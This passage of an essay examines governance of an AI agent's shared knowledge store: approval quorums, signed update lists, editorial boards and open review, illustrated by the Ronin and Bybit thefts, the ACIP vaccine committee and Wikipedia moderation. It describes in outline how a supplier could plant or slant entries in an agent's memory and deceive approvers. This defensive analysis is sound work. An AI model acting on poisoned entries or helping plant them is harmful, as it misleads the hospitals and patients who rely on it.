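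The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a long-lived store faces the risk repeatedly. If each approver has a 0.1 chance of being compromised each year, and the store replaces every compromised approver at year's end, the three-of-five rule has about a 16% chance of failing at least once in 20 years. If nobody notices or replaces compromised approvers, they accumulate, and the chance that an attacker holds at least three after 20 years exceeds 98%. A quorum therefore depends on someone checking the approvers as well as the entries.

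### Approvers who fail together

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. The five approvers may use the same email provider, or read proposals through the same program, or rely on the same forged inspection report. If all five used one language model to check entries, they would share its errors. Let $c$ be the probability that a common cause compromises all of them at once. The probability of capture becomes

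$$c + (1-c)\,P(X \ge k).$$

With a 5% chance of a common cause, the probability of capture when three approvals are required rises from 0.0086 to about 0.058. Requiring all five approvals lowers it only to 0.050. That change would make capture more than 800 times less likely if the approvers were fully independent, but here it removes only about a seventh of the risk. It also still lets any one approver block a correction.

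Reducing the common cause is much more effective. If the hospital lowers $c$ from 5% to 1%, perhaps by having approvers use different software, the probability of capture under the three-of-five rule is about 0.018, and the hospital can still approve writes when two approvers are missing. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one capture is about 70% with $c$ at 5% a year, even if the store recovers fully each time, and much lower with $c$ at 1%.

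### Waiting for answers

A quorum also lengthens the decision time, $T_{\text{decide}}$. Suppose each approver answers within a day with probability 0.7 and approves every sound correction. With 0.7 in place of $p$, the binomial formula gives a sound correction a 0.84 chance of passing on the first day if the rule requires three approvals, and a 0.17 chance if it requires all five.

If those who have not yet answered have the same 0.7 chance on each later day, the average wait is about 1.2 days for three approvals and 2.4 days for five. An extra day or two matters little for weekly glove orders, but an agent that doses sedatives can't wait even one day. A store for such an agent would need a faster way to suspend an entry, perhaps with fewer approvals than an addition requires.

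These averages are probably optimistic because absences also have common causes. Over a public holiday, four of the five offices may be closed, and an error found then will go uncorrected until they reopen.

### Honest errors in both directions

Honest approvers make mistakes too. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) start from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They argue that an organisation's structure affects both the errors its members make and how those errors add up.

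In a hierarchy, a proposal moves up a level only if the current level approves it, and the organisation accepts it only if the top level does. In a polyarchy, a proposal that one unit rejects can go to another, and a single approval is enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds the committee, in which every member judges each proposal, which passes if at least $k$ approve. A hierarchy accepts the same proposals as a committee that requires unanimity, and a polyarchy accepts the same proposals as a committee with $k=1$. A glove store could become a polyarchy by accident if one approval were enough and Birch could take a rejected entry to each approver in turn until it found a lenient one.

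Let $p_1$ be the probability that an approver accepts a sound entry and $p_2$ the probability that they accept a false one. The binomial formula gives $h_1$ and $h_2$, the corresponding probabilities for the committee as a whole. The results below are for five approvers who each accept 90% of sound entries and 20% of false ones.

| Approvals required | Sound entries accepted | False entries accepted |
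|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 3 | 99% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

The best threshold depends on what errors cost. Let $\alpha$ be the share of proposals that are sound, $z_1$ the benefit of accepting a sound one and $z_2$ the harm of accepting a false one. For a committee of fixed size, Sah and Stiglitz show that the best k maximises

$$h_1 - \beta h_2, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,z_2}{\alpha\, z_1}.$$

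If 80% of proposals are sound and a false entry does four times as much harm as a sound entry does good, $\beta$ is 1 and three approvals are best. If the harm is 40 times the good, $\beta$ is 10 and four approvals are best. The threshold should also rise when the quality of proposals falls. Birch could therefore slow the store down by submitting so many doubtful entries that the approvers adopt a stricter rule, even if none of those entries won a vote.

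A larger committee should require more approvals, but the number required should rise by less than the number of new members. When members are as likely to approve a bad write as to reject a good one, two extra members justify one extra approval. In that case, majority rule also gets closer to the best choice as the members' judgement improves.

Consulting the approvers one after another reduces the number of reviews but takes longer. With the error rates above, a false entry in a five-level hierarchy gets an average of 1.25 reviews before someone rejects it, while a committee always does five. If each approver has a 0.7 chance of answering each day, five consents in a row take about seven days on average, compared with 2.4 days when all five approvers start at once. Sah and Stiglitz point out that such delays may weaken the case for a hierarchy. A committee is usually better for a store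 in which corrections are urgent.

This theory fits a panel of honest experts better than it fits the five parties in the glove store. Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members want the same outcome and differ only in judgement, whereas the insurer may prefer cheaper gloves. They also treat each member's error rates as fixed, but an approver who expects four others to read the evidence may stop reading it. If that raises every approver's chance of accepting a false entry from 20% to 50%, the three-of-five committee accepts half of all false entries, while a single careful approver would accept 20%.

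Sah and Stiglitz partly answer a related worry, that members might vote strategically to offset each other's mistakes. If each member is more likely than not to be right about both good and bad projects, their best strategy is to follow their own judgement, whatever the others do. But this result concerns how approvers use what they know, and the hospital's approvers may never have looked at what they were approving.

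### How readers can check the host

A host can still withhold a signed retraction. Software distributors have dealt with the same problem for years, because computers download updates from servers that an attacker may control. The Update Framework, begun in 2009, specifies how to download updates safely from such servers. Its core ideas came from research that had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install software on Linux. The framework does not interpret the contents of the files it protects, so they could be entries in a knowledge store.

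It divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys and its own threshold of signatures.

| Role | What its holders sign | Use in the glove store |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role | Shows who the five approvers are |
| Targets | A list of digests of the approved files | Three approvers sign the current list of entries |
| Snapshot | The version number of every such list | Stops the host from combining old and new lists |
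| Timestamp | A frequently renewed statement identifying the latest snapshot | Lets the hospital's program see whether anything has changed |

The hospital's program starts with a trusted copy of the root list, which it must obtain by some route other than the host. It then counts valid signatures, at most one per key. The host would need the approvers' private keys to insert a false entry. The program also stores the latest version number it has accepted and rejects anything older, so the host cannot bring back last month's list after the program has accepted this month's.

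To replace keys, a new root list needs enough signatures from keys on the old list and enough from keys on the new one. If the old threshold is two and the new one is three, at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones must sign. A computer that has been offline for years can catch up by checking each version against the one before it. In the glove store, three of the current approvers would have to sign before another firm could replace the insurer, so the host could not fill the list with its allies.

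The Update Framework follows a principle its designers call compromise resilience, which means planning for keys to be stolen. This includes replacing keys quickly and placing little trust in those kept on internet-connected computers, such as the timestamp key, because thieves can reach them most easily.

Every signed list also has an expiry date. If a host withholds new lists, the hospital is left with an old one, and the program reports a possible freeze when it expires. The host can't hide the freeze beyond that date unless it also holds the timestamp key, which lets it keep renewing the statement that identifies an old snapshot. The freeze can then stay hidden until the lists signed by other parties expire, so those lists need short expiry periods too.

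With weekly orders, a withheld retraction would affect about one order if the expiry is seven days, but could affect 52 if it is 52 weeks. According to Red Hat's *Trusted Artifact Signer's implementation of The Update Framework*, 52 weeks is the default in one commercial product, though Red Hat recommends a shorter period. However, if approvers must sign every week, they can halt the agent by missing one. The specification lets each application decide what happens after an error, so the hospital would have to choose between suspending glove orders and relying on an expired list with a warning to staff.

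The mechanism carries over to agents almost unchanged, but it protects less than it may seem to. It proves only that the approvers signed a list, so a false entry passes if three of them sign it carelessly. Expiry dates reveal when approvers stop signing, but not when they renew the same list every week and ignore every proposed correction. The approvers could fix this by also signing a dated list of pending proposals, so that any hospital could see how old the oldest was.

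### Who held the Ronin keys

Cryptocurrency firms have used quorums to guard large sums, and thefts from these firms show how approvers' independence can fail. The game company Sky Mavis built the Ronin network. Ronin's bridge, which moved funds to and from the Ethereum network, had nine validators, computers that each held a key and confirmed transactions. The bridge released money when five of them signed. On 23 March 2022, thieves took from the bridge 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar.

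Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) records that Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the company's game, ran another. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Whoever controlled Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022 could therefore obtain five signatures.

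The binomial formula gives a five-of-nine rule with $p=0.1$ a capture probability of about 0.0009, assuming that a separate party holds each key. If one company holds four keys and can use a fifth, capturing that company is enough, and the probability rises to about 0.1, over a hundred times higher. The formula should count only parties that can fail separately, and by that measure Ronin's quorum came close to having a single operator.

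The approvers also had a poor view of the transactions. According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's later account of the theft, the company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It discovered the loss on 29 March, six days after the theft, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company promised that the rebuilt bridge would not release such sums without human involvement, which implies that the old one could. The signatures confirmed that the keys had been used to approve the withdrawals, but nobody had to consider whether the withdrawals made sense.

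According to Ronin, Sky Mavis set the approval threshold at five because some validators lagged behind the rest of the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. Under an eight-of-nine rule, any two validators that stop responding can block every withdrawal, and a company with four keys can do so alone. Sky Mavis also planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100. More keys would help only if they went to parties independent of Sky Mavis.

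### What the Bybit signers saw

At Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, the approvers kept control of their keys but approved the theft. The exchange lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025, in a theft that the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to North Korea. The money came from a multi-signature wallet, an account that releases funds only after several people have signed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that Bybit required at least three signers, and the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that all of them were Bybit employees.

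The signers used an interface from another company, Safe{Wallet}, to read what they were about to approve. MSMT, a group of 11 governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, reported in October 2025 that the interface showed the signers a routine internal transfer. They were actually approving a request to hand over control of the wallet. On the day of the theft, Bybit's co-founder Ben Zhou said all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens, as quoted in Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025).

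Bybit (2025) announced that outside investigators had found no sign of a compromise in its systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published a statement in which the wallet's makers said the compromise was on their side but reported no flaw in the contracts that count signatures. Each company had an interest in defending its own part of the system, but the two accounts agree that the signatures were valid and the quorum rule worked as designed.

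A higher threshold would probably have changed little. All the signers used the same interface, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out, so a fourth or fifth employee would have seen the same false description. The shared interface is a nearly pure example of the common cause $c$. The signers did have one separate source of information, the hardware devices that held their keys, but an analyst cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* believes they approved the transaction without checking its full details there.

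Adding a signer from a different organisation may not help either. WazirX, an Indian exchange, required three signatures from its own staff and one from Liminal, an outside custody firm, but still lost about $230 million in July 2024. MSMT reports that investigators found no evidence of compromise on the three WazirX devices. Security researchers suspect that someone altered the transaction so that it differed from the one the signers believed they were approving. This is unconfirmed, and Liminal has contested WazirX's accusations.

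Approvers of writes to an agent's store need separate ways to read each proposal, as well as separate keys. If all five read proposals on a web page run by the host, the host can show them a harmless entry and collect signatures for a different one. Each approver could instead download the text, compute its digest on their own computer, and compare it with the digest they are about to sign. They should also get evidence from different sources where possible, because a single forged inspection report can deceive all five unless one of them checks with the inspector.

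These thefts are poor evidence of how often quorums fail, because nobody has compared them with the number of similar wallets that were never emptied by thieves. The motives also differ, since a thief has the money within minutes and can keep it, whereas Birch profits from a false entry only until someone retracts it. Approvers can also read an entry such as "Birch recalled a batch in March" far more easily than a wallet transaction. That advantage shrinks when the entry is a ranking procedure written in code, where a small change to one line can reorder every supplier.

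### Approval and replication

In database engineering, "quorum" refers to a way of preventing data loss. A database may keep copies on $N$ servers and treat a write as saved once $W$ of them confirm that they have recorded it. If the glove store had five copies and required three confirmations, the failure of two servers would not erase a saved entry. But the servers confirm only that they have stored the text, so they would also record a false statement about Alder written by a single employee.

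A firm could truthfully advertise that "three of five nodes must agree" on every write while one person decides what gets written. To check for this, a customer can ask what a node does with a well-formed entry that is false. If every working node accepts it, the quorum protects against losing data when nodes fail, but it doesn't stop whoever submits the writes from controlling what the store contains.

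alphaonedev's *The governance gate* describes a memory store for agents in which a rule can allow a write at once, reject it, or make it wait for approval. Approval may come from a person, a particular agent, or a set number of votes from any mix of people and agents. In a sample policy for a research team, a memory needs two votes before it becomes permanent. The software holds the proposed action until it has enough votes and then carries it out. If the approvers reject it, the software keeps the content for auditors.

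This is k-of-n approval in form, but the documented rule doesn't require voters to be independent, so one operator could register three agents and cast three votes. The default policy also lets anyone create an entry without approval. The rule doesn't cover links between entries, even though agents follow those links to find entries.

When the store runs on several servers, a separate $W$-of-$N$ rule makes each decision durable by copying it to enough of them. The receiving servers do not recheck the approval, and alphaonedev states that the sender's verdict is authoritative. Someone who controlled one trusted server might therefore be able to send the others an unapproved entry. Under The Update Framework, readers would reject such an entry because each reader counts the approvers' signatures itself.

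None of the deployed agent stores examined here requires independent parties to approve a write. The memory system that Cuadros and colleagues describe relies on a single ratifier. A hospital or bank may run a store that does require independent approval without publishing its rules. No measurements from agents are yet available to replace the illustrative values of 0.1 for compromise and 0.7 for a prompt answer. A hospital that adopted a quorum would have to find out for itself how quickly and carefully its approvers read.

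## An independent editorial board decides

The approvers in a quorum usually have other work. The insurer sells policies and the nurses' union negotiates pay, so a proposal about glove recalls may wait for weeks, or get a signature from someone who has only skimmed it. An editorial board works only on the store. The glove store's board might have seven members, including an infection-control nurse, a materials engineer and a statistician, and decide by majority vote.

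The board members' expertise matters most for procedures. Three busy approvers might pass a ranking rule that ignores voluntary recalls, but a statistician would notice that the rule favours Birch.

A board can also publish its reasons, whereas a signature proves only that someone consented. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964, works this way. Its work groups review the evidence, and the full committee then discusses it and votes in public, according to the US Justice Department's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026). If a glove board explained why it had deleted Alder's certificate, Alder could point to the exact mistake.

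A board also provides continuity, which matters because a store may outlast everyone who works on it. When terms overlap, most members remember how they settled the last dispute about a lapsed certificate and can handle the next one the same way. Finally, a board can be independent of the host's commercial and political interests. xAI could both slant Grokipedia and let it stall because it ran the servers and judged the entries. A host that sells software to Birch has a reason to favour Birch that board members who earn nothing from either firm don't share.

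### Six questions about independence

All of this depends on the board being independent in practice. A hospital can check that by asking six questions:

1. Who appoints the members, and who can dismiss them, on what grounds?
2. How long are their terms, and do they end at different times?
3. Who pays for the board, and can the payer stop at short notice?
4. Who calls the meetings and sets the agenda?
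5. Which decisions bind the host, and what can the host change alone?
6. Which interests must members declare, and when must they abstain?

The evidence below comes from human institutions. The findings about appointments and money should apply well to agent stores, since a store's board would also consist of people whom somebody chooses and pays. The timings are less applicable because an agent may act on an entry far more often than a doctor consults a vaccine schedule.

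### Seventeen members removed at once

ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an agency of the US health department. The department is like a host because it runs the system that publishes and applies the recommendations. Under CDC's *Amendment to the Charter of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, the Health Secretary selects every member for overlapping terms of up to four years. The charter has no rule on dismissal.

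Overlapping terms are supposed to stop any one official from choosing the whole committee. Suppose a board has $n$ seats and terms of $L$ years that expire at even intervals. An official who can only fill vacancies needs about

$$t = L \cdot \frac{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1}{n}$$

years to choose a majority, where $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ is half of $n$, rounded down. With 17 members and four-year terms, that is about 2.1 years. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members on 9 June 2025 and announced the first replacements two days later. He had promised senators at his confirmation hearing that he would not alter the committee, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. Staggered terms gave no protection because nothing in the charter limited his power to dismiss.

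The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the federal judge, Murphy (2026), compared the old and new ways of choosing members. Selection had usually taken about two years. Staff asked widely for candidates, who submitted references and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed them. The new process took less than four months, even on the most generous reading. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. The government replied that all of them had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

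The new committee changed several recommendations in 2025. In September it voted to stop routinely recommending COVID vaccination and leave the decision to individual patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. Kevin Ault, a former member quoted by CIDRAP, said the committee had relied on a single study of the newborn dose when dozens existed.

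These events show that one official could replace the whole board, but they are weaker evidence that he captured it. Murphy's preliminary ruling concerned the committee's balance and how Kennedy had chosen its members. He did not decide whether its votes were medically wrong or whether anyone had exerted undue influence. Three of the new members also voted against the hepatitis B change. Still, the committee's written purpose was to control vaccine-preventable diseases effectively, and a committee with few vaccine experts is poorly equipped to do that.

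### The order that stopped the committee

On 16 March 2026, Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments and every vote the challenged committee had taken. The medical groups had asked him to forbid meetings, while the government wanted him to suspend only enough appointments to restore balance. He refused to pick individual members because a court that did so would in effect be choosing the committee. The two remaining members were too few for a quorum, so the committee could no longer "supply, change, or withdraw" any recommendation, as the US Justice Department complained in June.

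The government appealed only the part of the order that suspended the appointments. At a hearing on 6 October, reported in Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), the chief appeals judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained the legal basis for blocking the appointees. The medical groups' lawyer said the block protected public health.

By late 2026 Kennedy had still not seated replacements, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Jaxen's blog post *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* reports a call for nominations on 30 October, three cancelled meetings and a next meeting on 24–26 February 2027. If that meeting takes place, the committee will have been inactive for more than eleven months. The two sides disagree about who is to blame. Murphy left the department free to assemble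 a lawful committee, but the government argues that any new appointees would probably need the court's approval.

Older recommendations remain in force, so most patients notice little, but new products are affected. On 5 August 2026 regulators approved mFLUSIVA, a flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Private insurers do not have to cover it without a recommendation, and some patients have paid for it themselves, according to Money Talks News. An agent relying on a board in this state would keep buying last year's approved gloves and never consider a safer new type. It would also keep buying a glove that had since proved dangerous, because nobody could withdraw the old entry.

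The case shows that a two-year search, which makes it hard to fill a board with allies, also makes an empty board slow to refill. A glove board would therefore need a list of candidates who had already passed the checks, so that someone could take a vacant seat within days.

### Who calls the meetings

A host can slow a board without dismissing any members. Under CDC's published charter, a government employee chosen by the agency prepares every agenda, calls every meeting and may adjourn a meeting in the public interest. That charter provided for about three meetings a year. The next version set no number, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026) points out. The new version also made it optional to publish recommendations, with the reasoning behind them, in CDC's weekly bulletin.

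If absences or conflicts of interest leave too few members to vote at a meeting, the same employee may temporarily give votes to representatives of six government bodies. This allows the meeting to continue, but the temporary voters are the host's own staff.

The committee ceased to exist for a time in 2026. Its charter lasts two years, and CDC missed a new requirement on the timing of the public renewal notice. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), the charter lapsed and the agency had to re-establish the committee. CDC called this an administrative error, which shows that a board can disappear unintentionally when its legal existence depends on its host's paperwork.

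The department later posted a new charter that no longer required each member to have vaccine expertise, only that members as a group represent "a balanced range" of relevant expertise. The department, as host, had thus rewritten the standard Murphy used in deciding against it. A department spokeswoman told CIDRAP that the update would improve transparency, accountability and efficiency. But four medical societies objected in PIDS's *New ACIP Charter Will Delay Vaccine Access* (2026) that responsibility for governing the committee would pass to CDC's director, which they expected to make it more political.

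### Who pays

Most of the vaccine committee's budget goes on the staff who support its members. The 2026 notice in the Federal Register budgets $42,750 a year for the pay and travel of up to 19 members, or $2,250 each, out of a total of about $1.21 million, with three full-time staff. The earlier charter estimated about $2.17 million a year and 9.4 full-time staff. The two documents may count some costs differently, but a cut of that size would leave members with much less help in reading the evidence, and the payer can make it without changing any appointments.

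Security teams around the world rely on the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The non-profit MITRE runs it under a contract with the US government. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that funding for the catalogue would run out the next day. The government's cybersecurity agency extended the contract that night for 11 months. The catalogue was at risk because its only funder had nearly let the contract lapse, not because of any problem with its quality.

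The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, adds severity ratings and lists of affected products to CVE records. Its analysis slowed sharply in early 2024. In March 2025 NIST reported that it had returned to roughly its old pace but that submissions had grown by 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still rising. The next month it announced it would give low priority to flaws published before 2018.

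A glove board could have the same problem even if it stayed just as skilled and independent. If it can decide 20 proposals a week and submissions rise from 20 to 26, the queue grows by six a week. After a year the queue holds 312 proposals, and a new one waits almost 16 weeks if the board takes them in order. The board's funding therefore has to grow with its workload, or the board has to choose openly which proposals to leave undecided.

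### What binds the host

The vaccine committee's advice is binding for some purposes but not others. CDC's director may decline to adopt a recommendation, and private insurers don't have to cover a vaccine until the director adopts the committee's recommendation for it. But the Secretary must by law use the committee's own list when buying vaccines for a programme that supplies them free to children.

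In January 2026 the health department cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without asking for the committee's advice. Murphy found this probably unlawful and suspended the change 70 days later. The protection came from statutes and a court. A private glove store would lack that protection unless its contract supplied something similar, and even then an agent could do a great deal during a 70-day delay.

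Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has firmer protection on some of the six questions. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019. Under the board's charter, the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case. Meta must follow a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law.

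However, the board's recommendations on general policy are only advisory. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful conduct. The board could not prevent either change, and in April it criticised the company for acting hastily. Similarly, a glove store's board might be able to reinstate Alder's certificate while the host decides how much certificates count. The host could then leave every ruling in place and still determine which firm wins the order.

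### Conflicts of interest

Members of the vaccine committee may not vote where they have a financial conflict. A glove board needs such rules, since Birch could offer a member consulting work. But an official can also cite conflicts of interest to remove critics. Murphy recounts that Kennedy removed medical organisations from the committee's work groups on the ground that they were "special interest groups". The new charter added as advisers four groups that CIDRAP says have a history of anti-vaccine statements.

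A safer rule would define an interest by facts anyone can check, such as pay, shares or employment within the past three years, and would apply to every adviser. It should also cover whoever appoints the members. According to CIDRAP, Kennedy has earned millions of dollars working with lawyers who were suing a vaccine manufacturer, but rules that bind only members do not cover him, even though he selects them.

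### Accurate but too slow

Even a board that passed on all six questions might be no use to a fast agent. If meetings are $G$ days apart and the host takes $A$ days to adopt a decision, a correction submitted at a random time waits on average

$$T_{\text{decide}} = \frac{G}{2} + A.$$

With three meetings a year, meetings are about 122 days apart, so an error would wait an average of 61 days for the next one. In 2025 the vaccine committee voted on its annual flu recommendations on 26 June, and CDC adopted them 63 days later, on 28 August. If that delay were typical, a correction would take about 124 days on average. In that time, an agent that acted on the wrong entry every hour would do so almost 3,000 times, and the weekly glove buyer would place about 18 wrong orders.

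Better judgement cannot make up for this delay. Even if the board were right every time, the agent would still have acted 3,000 times on the false entry. Part of the delay comes from the board's strengths, since experts need time to read and the public needs notice of a meeting. That delay is often reasonable for vaccines, because doctors see the evidence change over months or years, but it is too long for a sedative dose.

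### Delegates, deadlines and provisional entries

Defenders of boards could reply that a board can appoint a standing delegate, a member on duty who decides urgent corrections at once, subject to review by the rest. Suppose the delegate answers within an hour but wrongly refuses one sound correction in ten, which then waits 124 days for the full board. The hourly agent would make about 300 errors per false entry on average, instead of almost 3,000. A hurried delegate would also accept more false corrections, so the board would have to check all of the delegate's decisions afterwards.

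Meta's Oversight Board offers some support for this reply. It has up to 90 days to decide ordinary cases and 30 days for expedited ones. It first used the expedited procedure in December 2023, for two posts about the war between Israel and Hamas, and published both decisions within two weeks of announcing the cases. So a board can move faster when it has planned for it. But an agent that acts hourly would take over 300 actions in two weeks, and two prominent cases cannot show how a delegate would cope with hundreds of routine ones.

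Published deadlines help only if they are set in days and missing one triggers some action. Under its earlier charter, the vaccine committee was to consider a newly licensed vaccine, as appropriate, at its next regular meeting, or else give an update. When the meetings stopped, that deadline never arrived, and mFLUSIVA went without a recommendation. Even a president's deadline may achieve little. Jaxen reports that health officials missed one set by executive order for new childhood vaccine recommendations, and that CDC's director wanted the committee to assess the draft.

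Provisional entries let an agent use new information before the board has finished reviewing it. Drug regulators also act before all the evidence is in. Money Talks News notes that they granted mFLUSIVA accelerated approval for people aged 65 and over based on immune responses, without waiting for a count of flu cases in that group. Similarly, a CVE record becomes public before the National Vulnerability Database has rated the flaw. These examples show that institutions can release knowledge in stages, but they do not show that an agent would treat the early stage with suitable caution. Ding and colleagues found that many agent memories store tentative notes and firm instructions in the same way. A provisional entry would therefore need an expiry date and a software-enforced limit on its use, such as allowing the agent to buy no more than one week's supply of gloves based on it.

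None of these replies has evidence from agents behind it.

### A board for the supplier records

The glove board could answer the six questions as follows.

| Question | A rule for the glove board | What a hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Hospitals, the regulator and the nurses' union each choose some members; only proven misconduct allows dismissal | Signed records of each appointment and dismissal |
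| Terms | Seven years, with one of the seven seats falling vacant each year | The list of end dates |
| Money | Customers pay two years ahead into an account the host cannot touch | The balance, and the length of the queue |
| Agenda | Any two members can call a meeting, and a correction goes on the agenda by itself after five days | The age of the oldest undecided correction |
| Binding force | The host applies every decision within an hour, including decisions on ranking procedures | The time between decision and change |
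| Conflicts | Nobody with recent pay or shares from a supplier votes on that firm or its rivals | A public register of interests and abstentions |

Under these terms, an official who controlled every appointment would need four years to choose a majority, and no single party controls them all. A former Birch manager who joined the board would have to abstain on Birch's recalls and on any ranking procedure that affected both Birch and Alder. He would also have to abstain on Alder's certificate, because harming a rival helps Birch as much as a favourable entry does.

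Suppose an inspector reports on Monday morning that the entry about Alder's lost certificate is false. The member on duty checks with the certifying body and provisionally restores the old record by noon. The full board confirms or reverses that decision within five days, before the next weekly order, and publishes its reasons. An agent that orders every hour would act on the duty member's judgement more than a hundred times before the board met, so the choice of duty member matters more for that agent than the choice of board.

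The cost limits where such a board makes sense. If a board cost $1.21 million a year, the US government's estimate for its vaccine committee, 200 hospitals sharing it would each pay about $6,000 a year. A single hospital with its own store would have to pay the full amount, and would probably do better to adopt only the duty member and the public register.

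## Anyone may contribute and reviewers decide

A hospital that can't afford a board could let the people who use the glove store look after it. Nurses, inspectors, suppliers and other hospitals would contribute, and some would act as reviewers. Volunteers maintain Wikipedia this way in more than 300 languages.

The main attraction is that more people look for errors. In the earlier example, staff needed 20 of the 26 days just to notice the false entry about Alder. Suppose each hospital has a 1% chance of noticing it in any given week. One hospital on its own would take 100 weeks on average. If $N$ hospitals check independently and any of them can report what it finds, the average wait in weeks is

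$$\frac{1}{1-0.99^N},$$

which is about 1.2 for 200 hospitals. The benefit depends on how many people read the entry with some care. For an unusual glove that only five hospitals buy, the wait is still about 20 weeks. An agent that retrieves the entry and places an order adds nothing to $N$ unless it compares the entry with another source.

Openness also makes bias easier to dispute. Wikipedia makes every revision of a page public, so a critic can point to the edit that introduced a slant and restore the earlier version. Grokipedia's public log, by contrast, changed after the fact.

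An open community is also harder for Birch to capture. Under the other arrangements, Birch could acquire the operator, corrupt three approvers or win over whoever appoints the board. In an open community, if one reviewer accepts a change that favours Birch, another may revert it an hour later. But Birch's own sales staff can also contribute, so much depends on how reviewers work and when they step in.

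### Review before or after publication

On most of Wikipedia, a change takes effect at once, and other editors review it afterward and undo it if they object. With this approach, an inspector's correction to the glove store would reach every agent within seconds, but so would a lie from Birch. If reviewers had to approve changes first, both would wait in a queue.

Some Wikipedia editions use software called FlaggedRevs, which publishes trusted users' changes immediately and holds everyone else's for review. Readers see the last approved version in the meantime. A reviewer can approve the new version, revert it, or edit it and publish the result. Each edition decides whom to trust. The German one automatically trusts account holders who have made at least 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment.

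Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, measured what happened when 17 editions switched the software on. They compared the 12 months before with the 12 months after, using a method called interrupted time series. For each edition $w$ and month $t$, counted from the start of the new system, they fitted

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_w t + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 D t + \varepsilon,$$

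where $Y$ is a monthly outcome, such as the number of edits, and $D$ is 0 before the switch and 1 after it. The term $\beta_w$ lets each edition have its own trend, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The immediate jump at the switch is $\beta_1$, and $\beta_2$ is any later change in the trend. Because German Wikipedia is far larger than, say, the Bosnian edition, Tran and colleagues measured every outcome in standard deviations of that edition's own monthly figures. The table gives the immediate jumps.

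| Monthly outcome | People without accounts | First-time account holders | Returning account holders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| All edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

The large falls in the top row show that far fewer bad edits reached readers. The software partly guarantees this by hiding edits until someone approves them, but the result also implies that reviewers weren't approving everything unread. We can't tell how many bad edits they approved that nobody later reverted, because an edit was counted as bad only if someone reverted it.

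Knowing that a reviewer would look first did not clearly lead contributors to make better edits. The editions also did not lose many newcomers. Among registered newcomers whose first edits stayed unpublished, about two-thirds edited again within 60 days, and the new system lowered that rate by only about 2%.

People without accounts may have been more discouraged. Their edits fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues write that this result misses the stricter significance threshold of 0.00625 that they set because they were running several tests, but the p-value they list is 0.003, which is below that threshold. The evidence for a deterrent effect may therefore be stronger than their summary suggests. Such a loss would harm a knowledge store about gloves, which needs contributors like a nurse who has seen one batch tear and will never write about gloves again.

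The small and uncertain results elsewhere in the table don't prove the system had no effect. Tran and colleagues estimate that their method would detect a jump of 0.4 standard deviations at least 80% of the time, so it could easily miss smaller ones. The averages also combine wikis with very different review times. An edit by someone without an account waited a median of two hours on German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 users with the right to review, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422.

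### How quickly editors undo bad edits

The safety of review after publication depends on how long bad edits stay up. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) measures this for English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and finds that roughly 35% of reverts took more than 30 minutes. The method probably underestimates these times because it assumes that each revert undid the edit just before it. If an error sat on a page for a year and someone fixed a comma ten minutes before an editor removed both changes, the method would record ten minutes.

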